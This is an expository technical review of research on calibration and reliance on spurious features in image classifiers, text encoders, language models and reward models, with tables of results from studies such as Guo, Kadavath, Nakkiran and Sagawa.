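| Deep averaging network | News articles, 20 topics | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| TreeLSTM | Film reviews, two labels | 6.6% | 1.8% |

More flexible corrections did no better than the single-number correction. One that fitted a matrix of numbers left the 110-layer network with an ECE of 25%, worse than with no correction, because it overfitted the held-out pictures. The success of the single-number correction suggests that the networks were too confident by a similar factor on most inputs.

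Network size may also explain only part of the differences in the table. The 152-layer network had a third of the calibration error of the 110-layer one and was trained on 1.3 million photographs instead of 45,000. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the comparison is consistent with the experiment by Carrell and colleagues, in which networks became overconfident when trained repeatedly on the same pictures.

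### How the finding weakened within vision

The newer image models that Minderer and colleagues found to be well calibrated in 2021 included two families that don't use convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. They were still better calibrated than older designs after temperature scaling, so their advantage was not only a better overall level of confidence.

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the larger models in most families had slightly higher calibration errors than the smaller ones, so a weak version of the 2017 trend remained. Under distribution shift, such as blur or pixelation, larger models were usually better calibrated.

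The effect on ordinary pictures was small and rarely mattered in practice. Minderer and colleagues compared a large convolutional model with a small one whose expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.9 percentage points lower but whose error rate was 8 percentage points higher. They assigned a penalty to each wrong answer and a smaller penalty to each answer the model withheld. The larger model had the lower total penalty even when the models withheld up to 70% of their answers.

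The way researchers measure ECE can also create or hide an effect of model size. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 50% confidence, chance alone will typically put its accuracy about 4 percentage points above or below 50%, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which adds noise, especially for less accurate models. Minderer and colleagues found that, in one family of convolutional models, changing the number of bins could reverse the relation between accuracy and calibration. A small difference in ECE between a large and a small model is therefore weak evidence that size affects calibration, unless the difference remains when the bins are changed.

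### Text encoders

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared BERT and RoBERTa with DA and ESIM, two older text networks that had no comparable pretraining. They trained all four to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same, and which of four endings best continues a description. They tested each network on data like its training data and on a different dataset for the same task. Each cell gives the ECE in percentage points, first on data like the training data and then on the different dataset.

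| Model | Parameters | Inference | Paraphrase | Choosing an ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.4 million | 1.0 / 8.8 | 3.4 / 9.8 | 6.0 / 40.4 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 1.3 / 12.8 | 3.7 / 8.4 | 7.0 / 19.6 |
| BERT | 110 million | 2.5 / 7.0 | 2.7 / 8.5 | 2.5 / 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 1.9 / 3.6 | 2.3 / 9.6 | 1.8 / 11.9 |

On familiar data, ESIM, the larger of the two older networks, was more accurate but slightly worse calibrated than the other on all three tasks, which matches the 2017 trend. BERT broke the trend on two of the three tasks, despite having more than 25 times as many parameters as ESIM. But BERT has a different architecture and much more pretraining, so the effect of its size can't be isolated. RoBERTa is the same size as BERT but was pretrained more thoroughly, and it was better calibrated than BERT on familiar data in all three tasks. For image models, however, Minderer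 and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more pretraining data.

All four models did worse on new data. In the hardest test, they chose among endings, and the wrong ones were designed to exploit shortcuts that pretrained models rely on. Temperature scaling didn't solve the problem, because the best temperatures were between 0.99 and 1.39 for familiar data but as high as 3.61 for new data. With a temperature fitted on familiar data, BERT's ECE on the hardest test was still about 13 points.

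Desai and Durrett had more success there with label smoothing, which trains a model to assign the correct label a probability of 90% instead of 100%. This lowers the model's confidence everywhere, so it helps only where the model was overconfident. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on the hardest test from 11.9 to 2.1 points but raised it on familiar data from 1.8 to 8.8.

In *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Dan and Roth (2021) isolated the effect of size much better. They fine-tuned five versions of BERT, from 4 million to 110 million parameters, with the same architecture and pretraining data. On familiar data, size had no consistent effect. From the smallest model to the largest, ECE rose from 4.5 points to 8.1 on film reviews but fell from 3.1 to 1.5 on question pairs.

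On new data for the sentence-inference task, the smallest model had an ECE of 19.6 points and the largest 7.3. Accuracy may explain much of this difference, since the smallest model was right 48% of the time and the largest 70%. When the models moved from comparing questions to comparing tweets, all five were about equally accurate, and their ECEs differed by less than 2.5 points.

Larger models were little or no worse calibrated on familiar data and somewhat better calibrated on unfamiliar data, much as Minderer and colleagues found. The results for text encoders therefore differ from those for the image classifiers of 2017 but are fairly similar to those for the classifiers of 2021.

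### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

An encoder with a fixed list of labels gives each label a probability. A model that writes its answers has no such list, so researchers use three measures of its confidence.

Token probability is the closest measure to the class probabilities an image classifier provides. If a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. This measure works badly for free text because the model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

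Sampling avoids this problem by measuring how often repeated answers agree in meaning, but it takes a lot of compute because the model has to run dozens of times for each question.

Stated confidence is the percentage the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. This measure works with any chatbot and takes one run. But the percentage is generated text, and nothing in the model's design forces it to match either of the other two measures.

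A model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on another. Studies that seem to conflict on how network size affects calibration have often used different measures.

### Base models and the effect of post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used token probabilities to measure the calibration of base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options, larger models were better calibrated in almost every case, the reverse of the 2017 finding. Putting a few solved examples before the question also improved calibration.

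The result depended on the format of the questions, however. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

They also had models write an answer and then give the probability that it was true. With no examples to follow, this probability stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

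In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. The largest models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, code and story completion, their predictions were often badly calibrated, and mostly too low. Distribution shift is still a problem at 52 billion parameters, as it was for encoders, but here it made the models underconfident.

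*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also compared an older and a newer model, using medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 assigned an answer a probability of about 96%, the answer was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time. This suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differ in more than size.

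The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a cleaner comparison because it covers one model before and after post-training. The base model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and post-training made the match significantly worse. Both versions answered the same questions, so neither the change from images to text nor the choice of test can explain the difference.

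A simple calculation shows why training for reward can have this effect. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70% chance that A is right and a 30% chance that B is. Under the ordinary loss, the best a model can do is give A 70%. Now suppose that training pays 1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model picks A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 1. The model earns most by always answering A, so training pushes its probability towards 100% even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

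Such sharpening may be easy to undo if it affects all answers to a similar degree. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained with human feedback was very poorly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

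Fine-tuning does not always damage calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, both before and after fine-tuning, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. Post-training includes several kinds of training, and the loss each one uses may affect calibration more than the fact that it comes after pretraining.

### Why lower loss brings calibration

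Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) explain why the loss matters. They measured confidence by sampling and called a model semantically calibrated if that confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where 70% of the samples agree in meaning, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time. Semantic calibration is surprising in a base model because training scores only individual tokens, not the meaning of a whole answer.

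Their argument begins with a model that fails this test. Say that it is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. In the simplest case, with two possible answers, its average loss on those questions is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If it lowered its confidence to 60% on all of them, the loss would be

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 ≈ 0.673

The model can make this improvement without learning any new facts, just by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer whenever its confidence is 70%.

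For free text, the adjustment has to cover every wording of the favourite answer. It multiplies the probability of each such wording by the same factor and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1:

new p(text) ∝ p(text) · exp(τ) if the text gives the favourite answer, and p(text) otherwise

Here τ can depend only on the model's confidence. In the example, τ ≈ −0.44 lowers 70% to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this form can lower its loss. The equivalence also holds approximately, so if these adjustments can lower a model's loss only slightly, the model must be close to calibrated.

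The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, since it uses enormous computation to reduce exactly this loss. The assumption is plausible and fairly weak, because it doesn't require the best possible model. They then have to work out when the improvement is easy to learn.

A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as an eventual answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on, even if the answer will begin "The capital of". This requires the model to predict in advance how likely it is to answer "Paris", but not to identify the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that if the model has this prediction at every step, a small additional calculation is enough to make the adjustment.

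### Testing the predictions

The theory leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Reinforcement learning and similar methods can break calibration, because they don't minimise the ordinary loss. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because a model working through a hard problem often can't predict its final answer before it starts.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. This gave more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style.

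Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, but many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B that differ only in their training. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version that then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, was significantly worse calibrated. The theory predicted that calibration might worsen at this step, because preference optimisation, unlike fine-tuning on examples, doesn't use the ordinary loss.

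Reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. If 20 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 30 end in scattered mistakes, the most common answer is right but its share is only 40%. If this happens on most problems, accuracy by this measure is close to 100% while confidence is far lower. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

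The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They gave base models a small add-on and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's sampled answers. Calibration was usually good where this was easy to learn and poor where it was hard. A developer could run this check without knowing the correct answers.

Size made no visible difference to calibration in base models that answered directly. Even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improves with size, but they measured the probability a model assigned to a lettered option. Small models may handle that format badly even when their sampled answers are calibrated. Neither study found that larger base models are more overconfident, so the 2017 finding doesn't carry over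 to them.

The theory also does not guarantee good calibration when the training text is wrong, because a model with low loss predicts the answers in that text whether or not they are true. If most web pages repeat a misconception, a well-trained model will repeat it with high confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. However, Kadavath and colleagues had found their large models well calibrated on that test when the prompt showed the answer options, so the problem may depend on the question format.

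### Why image classifiers were different

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the gap between language models and image classifiers to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers usually care about the error rate, and often continue after the loss has begun to rise. In the 2017 training run, for example, continuing improved accuracy by two points but made the probabilities worse.

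This account may also explain why size mattered in 2017, since a larger network can fit a small training set more completely and then keep gaining confidence. BERT falls between the 2017 classifiers, which made hundreds of passes over their training data, and base models, which make roughly one. Dan and Roth fine-tuned BERT models of different sizes for two to four passes and found no consistent effect of size when they tested on familiar data.

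Minderer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made convolutional vision models more accurate and worse calibrated, as expected. But their model families still differed in calibration after temperature scaling had removed the general overconfidence, which they suspected was due to architecture. The point at which training stops may therefore explain most of the gap, but not all of it.

If the account is right, fine-tuning base models of several sizes for many passes on a small dataset should make the largest model overconfident first. None of these language model studies ran that experiment.

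### Assistants at work

The models people use have been post-trained, and their overconfidence has practical consequences. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as content moderators on a balanced mixture of harmful and harmless items from seven datasets. All six were overconfident, as measured by their token probabilities. Temperature scaling, with one temperature per model, reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, so this 2017 remedy carries over well even though the 2017 trend with size does not.

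Temperature scaling doesn't change any decisions, and a moderation model can make serious errors that an average doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 3 points on harmful items but 73 on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful content.

Reasoning didn't damage calibration in Hu's test. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before deciding had an ECE of 11 points, compared with 37 for the ordinary version, and was much more accurate. Hu measured the probability of the final decision after one chain of reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared answers across many chains, so disagreement between chains lowered their measure of confidence but not Hu's.

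Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for every moderator that Hu could test on both, but that doesn't make it reliable elsewhere. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer questions from a school science test and TruthfulQA and to give a confidence score. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, regardless of size.

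In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on the science questions rose from 34% for the smallest model to 92% for the largest, while confidence hardly changed. ECE fell from 50 points to 2 because accuracy had caught up with confidence. The lower ECE therefore doesn't show that larger models are better at expressing doubt.

Temperature scaling can't repair the smallest of these models. A single confidence score c describes a choice between "right" and "wrong", and scaling it gives

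c′ = σ(log(c / (1 − c)) / T)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. A stated confidence of 90% becomes 75% at T = 2 and about 50.5% at T = 100, but no temperature takes it below 50%. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was right on 22% of the TruthfulQA questions, so if all its scores start above 50%, its ECE must stay above 27 points. Shen measured 28. Adding a constant to the log-odds as well, a method called Platt scaling, brought it down to 6. Token probabilities over four options don't have this problem, because a high enough temperature takes each of them towards 25%.

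Even a corrected score may not help much in deciding which answers to check. A model that is right 89% of the time and always reports 89% is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Gemma3-12B came close to this on the science questions, where it was 89% accurate but a right answer had only a 51% chance of getting a higher score than a wrong one, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Shen also looked for a confidence threshold above which a user could be statistically assured that at most 20% of answers were wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had one.

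## Do language models rely on spurious features as image classifiers do?

A classifier with 95% average accuracy may still get most examples of one unusual kind wrong. In image classifiers, the usual reason is reliance on a spurious feature, such as a background that normally appears with the object. Researchers have tested text models for this weakness in the same way as image classifiers. They divide the test examples into groups, including some where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

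### How a high average hides a failure

The standard image test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear over an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give the sizes of the four training groups:

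| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right (95%). But it would get every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

Real networks use the bird, though less than their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on its worst group, waterbirds on land. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so mislabelling 40% of them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

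The gap was wider on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to classify whether a person's hair is blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group, although it classified almost every training picture in every group correctly.

### Spurious words

MultiNLI (also known as MNLI) is a dataset of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Its spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word and 30% of the pairs without one, calculated from the group sizes that LaBonte and colleagues list.

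This shortcut is much weaker than the one in Waterbirds, because only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word. Labeling those pairs "contradiction" and giving all others the most common remaining label would be right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Its spurious feature is any mention of a demographic group, such as women, Muslims or gay people. About 16% of comments that mention such a group are toxic, compared with 8% of other comments. A classifier given only this feature would be most accurate if it labelled every comment non-toxic. It would then be right on 89% of all comments but on none of the toxic ones. A low worst-group score on CivilComments may therefore come partly from the rarity of toxic comments, as well as from reliance on mentions of demographic groups.

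### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a tiny group contributes almost nothing. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ L(θ, x, y) for examples in group g ]

This is the formula for adversarial training, with a choice of group replacing the change to the input. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues kept a weight for each group, increased it when that group's loss was high, and scaled each training update by the group's weight. This requires labeling every training example with its group.

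With standard settings, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. A large network can fit its whole training set, and once the training loss is near zero in every group, group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

Group DRO worked when something kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. After a single pass over the Waterbirds pictures, it reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group, while ordinary training reached 6.7% because one pass taught the network little beyond the common groups. When BERT's training stopped after a few passes over MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% without it. A strong penalty on large weights also made group DRO work on both image datasets, but it didn't help BERT.

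Upweighting, a simpler remedy, helped on images but not on text. It counts each example from a rare group more heavily, so that all groups contribute equally to the loss. It raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 48% to 83% on CelebA, but lowered it from 66% to 65% on the text dataset MultiNLI. There, the network seemed to concentrate on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

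### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on backgrounds have failed to learn to recognise birds. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds, and it reached 73.8% accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird type and background it classified least accurately. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. The same change raised the score from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well, but they gave the background too much weight when both bird and background were present.

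The weighting happens largely in the last layer, which adds up the features from the layers below to produce a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the rest of the network and replaced the last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. This amounts to a logistic regression, and it needs group labels only for the held-out set. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy from their comparison, which used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

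| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 93.5% / 91.4% | 94.2% / 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% | 82.1% / 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 88.9% / 69.9% | 87.2% / 70.1% |

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether group DRO teaches a network better features than ordinary training does. If it does, group DRO should keep its lead after both networks get a new last layer. On Waterbirds, group DRO started far ahead in worst-group accuracy, at 90.6% to 68.8%, but with new last layers ordinary training was slightly ahead, at 91.1% to 90%. On every image and text dataset tested, training designed to protect the worst group improved that group's accuracy by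 at most 1 or 2 points once the last layer had been refitted. BERT, like the image networks, had learned most of the features it needed but weighted them badly, so this more specific finding carries over to language models along with the general one that models use shortcuts.

Retraining the last layer has limits even within vision. In one of their artificial tests, Kirichenko and colleagues put an easy digit above a harder picture and made the digit predict the label perfectly. When the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, they could still recover the information about it from inside the network, but when it was a car or a truck, much of that information was missing. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found on medical data that retraining the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy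 while leaving the network susceptible to the spurious feature.

Both remedies lower average accuracy, because a spurious feature helps prediction on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a version of this trade-off for linear regression, where some reliance on the spurious feature can reduce error on such data.

### Why the gains differ between images and text

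Group DRO worked about as well on MultiNLI as on CelebA, judged by how far the worst group's accuracy remained below the average. With group DRO, that gap was about 4 points on both datasets and about 2 on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose by 42 points on CelebA and only 12 on MultiNLI, but comparing these gains is unfair to text. BERT's average on MultiNLI was 83%, so its worst group had much less room to rise.

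Retraining the last layer left a gap of 7 points on MultiNLI and only 1 to 3 points on the image datasets. On CivilComments, both methods left gaps of 17 to 19 points. So the difference between images and text depends on the dataset and the method.

One likely reason is that a background can be separated from a bird, whereas a negation word is part of what a sentence means. If the lake behind a gull is replaced with grey, the picture still shows a gull, so a network can safely give the background no weight. But "The museum never opens on Mondays" follows from "The museum is closed on Mondays", while "The museum opens on Mondays" contradicts it. A network that ignored negation would be wrong about both kinds of sentence. It has to learn when a negation makes a contradiction and when it doesn't, which is a large part of the task, and retraining the last layer can help only if the layers below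 already represent that difference. Mentions of groups are similar, because the same word can be the target of an insult in one comment and the author's self-description in another.

This would explain why last-layer retraining in particular does less for MultiNLI. It can't be the whole explanation for CivilComments, because toxic comments are also rare there, and Kirichenko and colleagues reported the worst of 16 overlapping groups instead of four or six, which tends to give a lower number. A cleaner test would use text with a removable shortcut, such as a meaningless tag attached to most toxic comments. If the remedies worked as well there as they do on Waterbirds, the obstacle would be that shortcut words usually also carry meaning, rather than that the data is text.

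### A few hundred counterexamples

By 2020, several groups had noticed that pretrained text encoders did better than older models on tests designed to defeat shortcuts. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found an explanation other than the variety of the pretraining text.

They studied another shortcut in MultiNLI, where the second sentence usually follows from the first if all its words also occur in the first. The HANS test contains pairs for which this fails, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". They also trained models to recognise pairs of questions from the website Quora that have the same meaning. The shortcut there is that two questions made of the same words usually mean the same. The PAWS test contains pairs for which this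 fails because swapping words changes the meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?".

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
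| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Without pretraining, BERT did no better than chance on HANS. Pretraining improved accuracy, and so did a larger model and more pretraining text (RoBERTa had ten times as much as BERT). None of these changes improved accuracy on PAWS much.

Tu and colleagues then searched the training data for examples that contradict the shortcuts. In 727 of the 393,000 pairs in MultiNLI (less than 0.2%), every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, yet the second doesn't follow from it. To test whether such examples mattered, they ranked all the non-entailment pairs by how many words the two sentences shared and removed them, starting with those that shared the most.

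Accuracy on HANS fell steadily as the researchers removed more of the training examples where word overlap is misleading. Once the removed examples came to about 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause a similar drop. Pretraining had helped the models learn more from the few examples where word overlap is misleading, rather than making them rely less on word overlap in general.

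The breakdown of HANS by type supports this. In 85% of the 727 counterexamples, the second sentence simply reuses words from the first. BERT-base scored 76% on HANS pairs of that kind, but 53% on pairs where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, like the one about the manager and the tourists.

The PAWS results fit the same account, but some patterns take more examples to learn. The Quora data contain 247 counterexamples, but the differences in PAWS are subtler and its sentences are more than twice as long. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on the challenge data, every model soon reached 100% on HANS, while 12,000 PAWS examples brought them only to around 90%. Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT-base from 36% to 46% on PAWS. Most of that gain disappeared when they removed the counterexamples from the Quora data, so the extra datasets had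 mostly helped the model learn from those few counterexamples.

Longer fine-tuning also helped. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when average accuracy stops improving will therefore stop too soon for the rare cases. However, the loss on held-out MultiNLI examples rose during the later passes while accuracy stayed flat. Guo and colleagues saw the same rise in held-out loss as their image classifier became overconfident, so the training that fixes a shortcut may also worsen calibration.

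### The same experiment on pictures

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) repeated much of this work on Waterbirds. It compared vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, with convolutional networks. It also varied the pretraining data, using either standard ImageNet, with 1.3 million pictures, or a larger version with 12.8 million. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the largest model of each type.

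| Architecture | 1.3 million pictures | 12.8 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional network | 60.3% | 80.5% |

The transformer was more robust than the other design after pretraining on the larger dataset but less robust after pretraining on the smaller one, so neither design is more robust in itself. The two transformers were also pretrained with different image augmentation, so the dataset may not explain the whole 45-point difference.

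As with text, the advantage depended on counterexamples. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90% of the 56 waterbirds on land, leaving about five, the convolutional network's accuracy on the worst group fell almost to chance, while the transformer's declined more slowly. As in BERT, longer fine-tuning helped the rare groups, whose accuracy kept improving until about 50 passes through the data, after average accuracy had stopped improving at about 30.

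They also measured reliance on the background more directly, by pasting the same bird onto land and onto water and checking whether a correct answer stayed correct when the background changed. It did 94% of the time for the best transformer and 72% of the time for the transformer with less pretraining.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) compared models with and without pretraining, using ResNets on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI. The pretrained models did better on the worst group for both images and text. Together with the removal experiments, this favours the view that training explains reliance on spurious features more than the type of input does.

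Results on Waterbirds may overstate the benefit of pretraining, however, because ImageNet already contains many birds. BERT has a similar advantage on MultiNLI, which consists of ordinary English. Izmailov and colleagues make a related point about satellite images and chest X-rays, which look so unlike ImageNet that a network has to learn most of the relevant features from the new data. Pretraining may help less on specialised tasks, whether they involve images or text.

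### Do larger models rely more on shortcuts?

One vision result suggested that scale makes the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of many sizes while upweighting the rare groups. Larger networks were more accurate on average but less accurate on the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 26% for the narrowest network to more than 60% for the widest ones. On Waterbirds, where they varied only the size of a simple classifier on top of a fixed network, it rose from 27% to at least 42%.

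They explain this by how much a model can memorise. In an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, they gave each example a noisy genuine feature and a clean spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time. Their settings imply that even a model making the best possible use of the genuine feature would get about 16% of examples wrong. A large model can fit every example by following one feature and memorising the exceptions, which number 300 for the spurious feature and about 480 for the genuine one. If training favours solutions that need less memorising, the large model will rely on the spurious feature. A small model can't memorise 300 examples, and upweighting them increases the loss from mistakes on them, so it has to use the genuine feature.

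If the explanation is right, the effect should vanish when the groups are equal in size, because the spurious feature would then leave 1,500 exceptions. The effect did vanish, and larger models then had the lower worst-group error. Discarding most of the common examples should also help. A large network trained on under 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

The finding concerns training with upweighted groups, so it is narrower than its usual summary. Without upweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. Pham and colleagues studied training without upweighting more thoroughly and found that larger models were never noticeably worse. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group of Waterbirds, and so did larger pretrained BERT models on MultiNLI. Size made little difference on CelebA or in any of the models trained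 from scratch.

LaBonte and colleagues came closer to the 2020 conditions by balancing the labels, which doesn't require knowing the groups. One way is to show the network examples of the rarer label more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, this made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, probably because the network was trained on the same few rare examples so often that it overfitted them. Another way is to discard examples of the more common label. This worked well on CelebA but badly on Waterbirds, because cutting the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds also reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

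Larger models generally did better on the worst group when a suitable kind of balancing was used. This was true of both image models and BERT models with 4 to 109 million parameters. The gains reached 40 points in models that never completely fitted their training data, such as BERT on MultiNLI. With no balancing or the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse, with the largest drop on CivilComments.

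So the 2020 result can reappear in text under conditions like those that produced it in images, but it isn't a general rule in either. Models trained on CelebA, an image dataset, and CivilComments, a text dataset, collapsed under the same treatment. The two datasets share a label imbalance, with six to eight examples of the common label for each example of the rare one. All these text models are tiny by current standards, though, and none of the experiments shows whether the trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

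### Prompted models

People now usually give a language model a task by describing it in a prompt, so there is no training set for that task in which to count or rebalance groups. The model may learn a shortcut from the pretraining text, from post-training or from the examples in the prompt. If every toxic example in a moderation prompt mentions a religion, the model may wrongly treat mentions of religion as a sign of toxicity, as BERT could learn to do from CivilComments.

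The tests carry over to language models more easily than the remedies. Anyone with a few hundred labelled examples can sort them into groups and report the model's accuracy on the worst group. The text equivalent of pasting birds onto different backgrounds is to swap one group's name for another in a comment, check that the correct label hasn't changed, and count how often the model's answer changes. Old public datasets such as MultiNLI and HANS are less suitable because they have been online for years, and the answers may have been in a model's pretraining data.

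### Reward models

Spurious features matter more in reward models, which developers use in post-training to score an assistant's answers. A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number r. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, by lowering the loss

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The better answer is often the longer one, or the one that agrees with the user, so both length and agreement can become shortcuts.

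Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A reward model that scored answers only by length, with longer answers scoring higher, would be right 70% of the time, which might look respectable for a task on which people often disagree. But it would be wrong on every pair where people prefer the shorter answer. Reporting accuracy separately for those pairs would reveal the problem, as worst-group accuracy does for Waterbirds.

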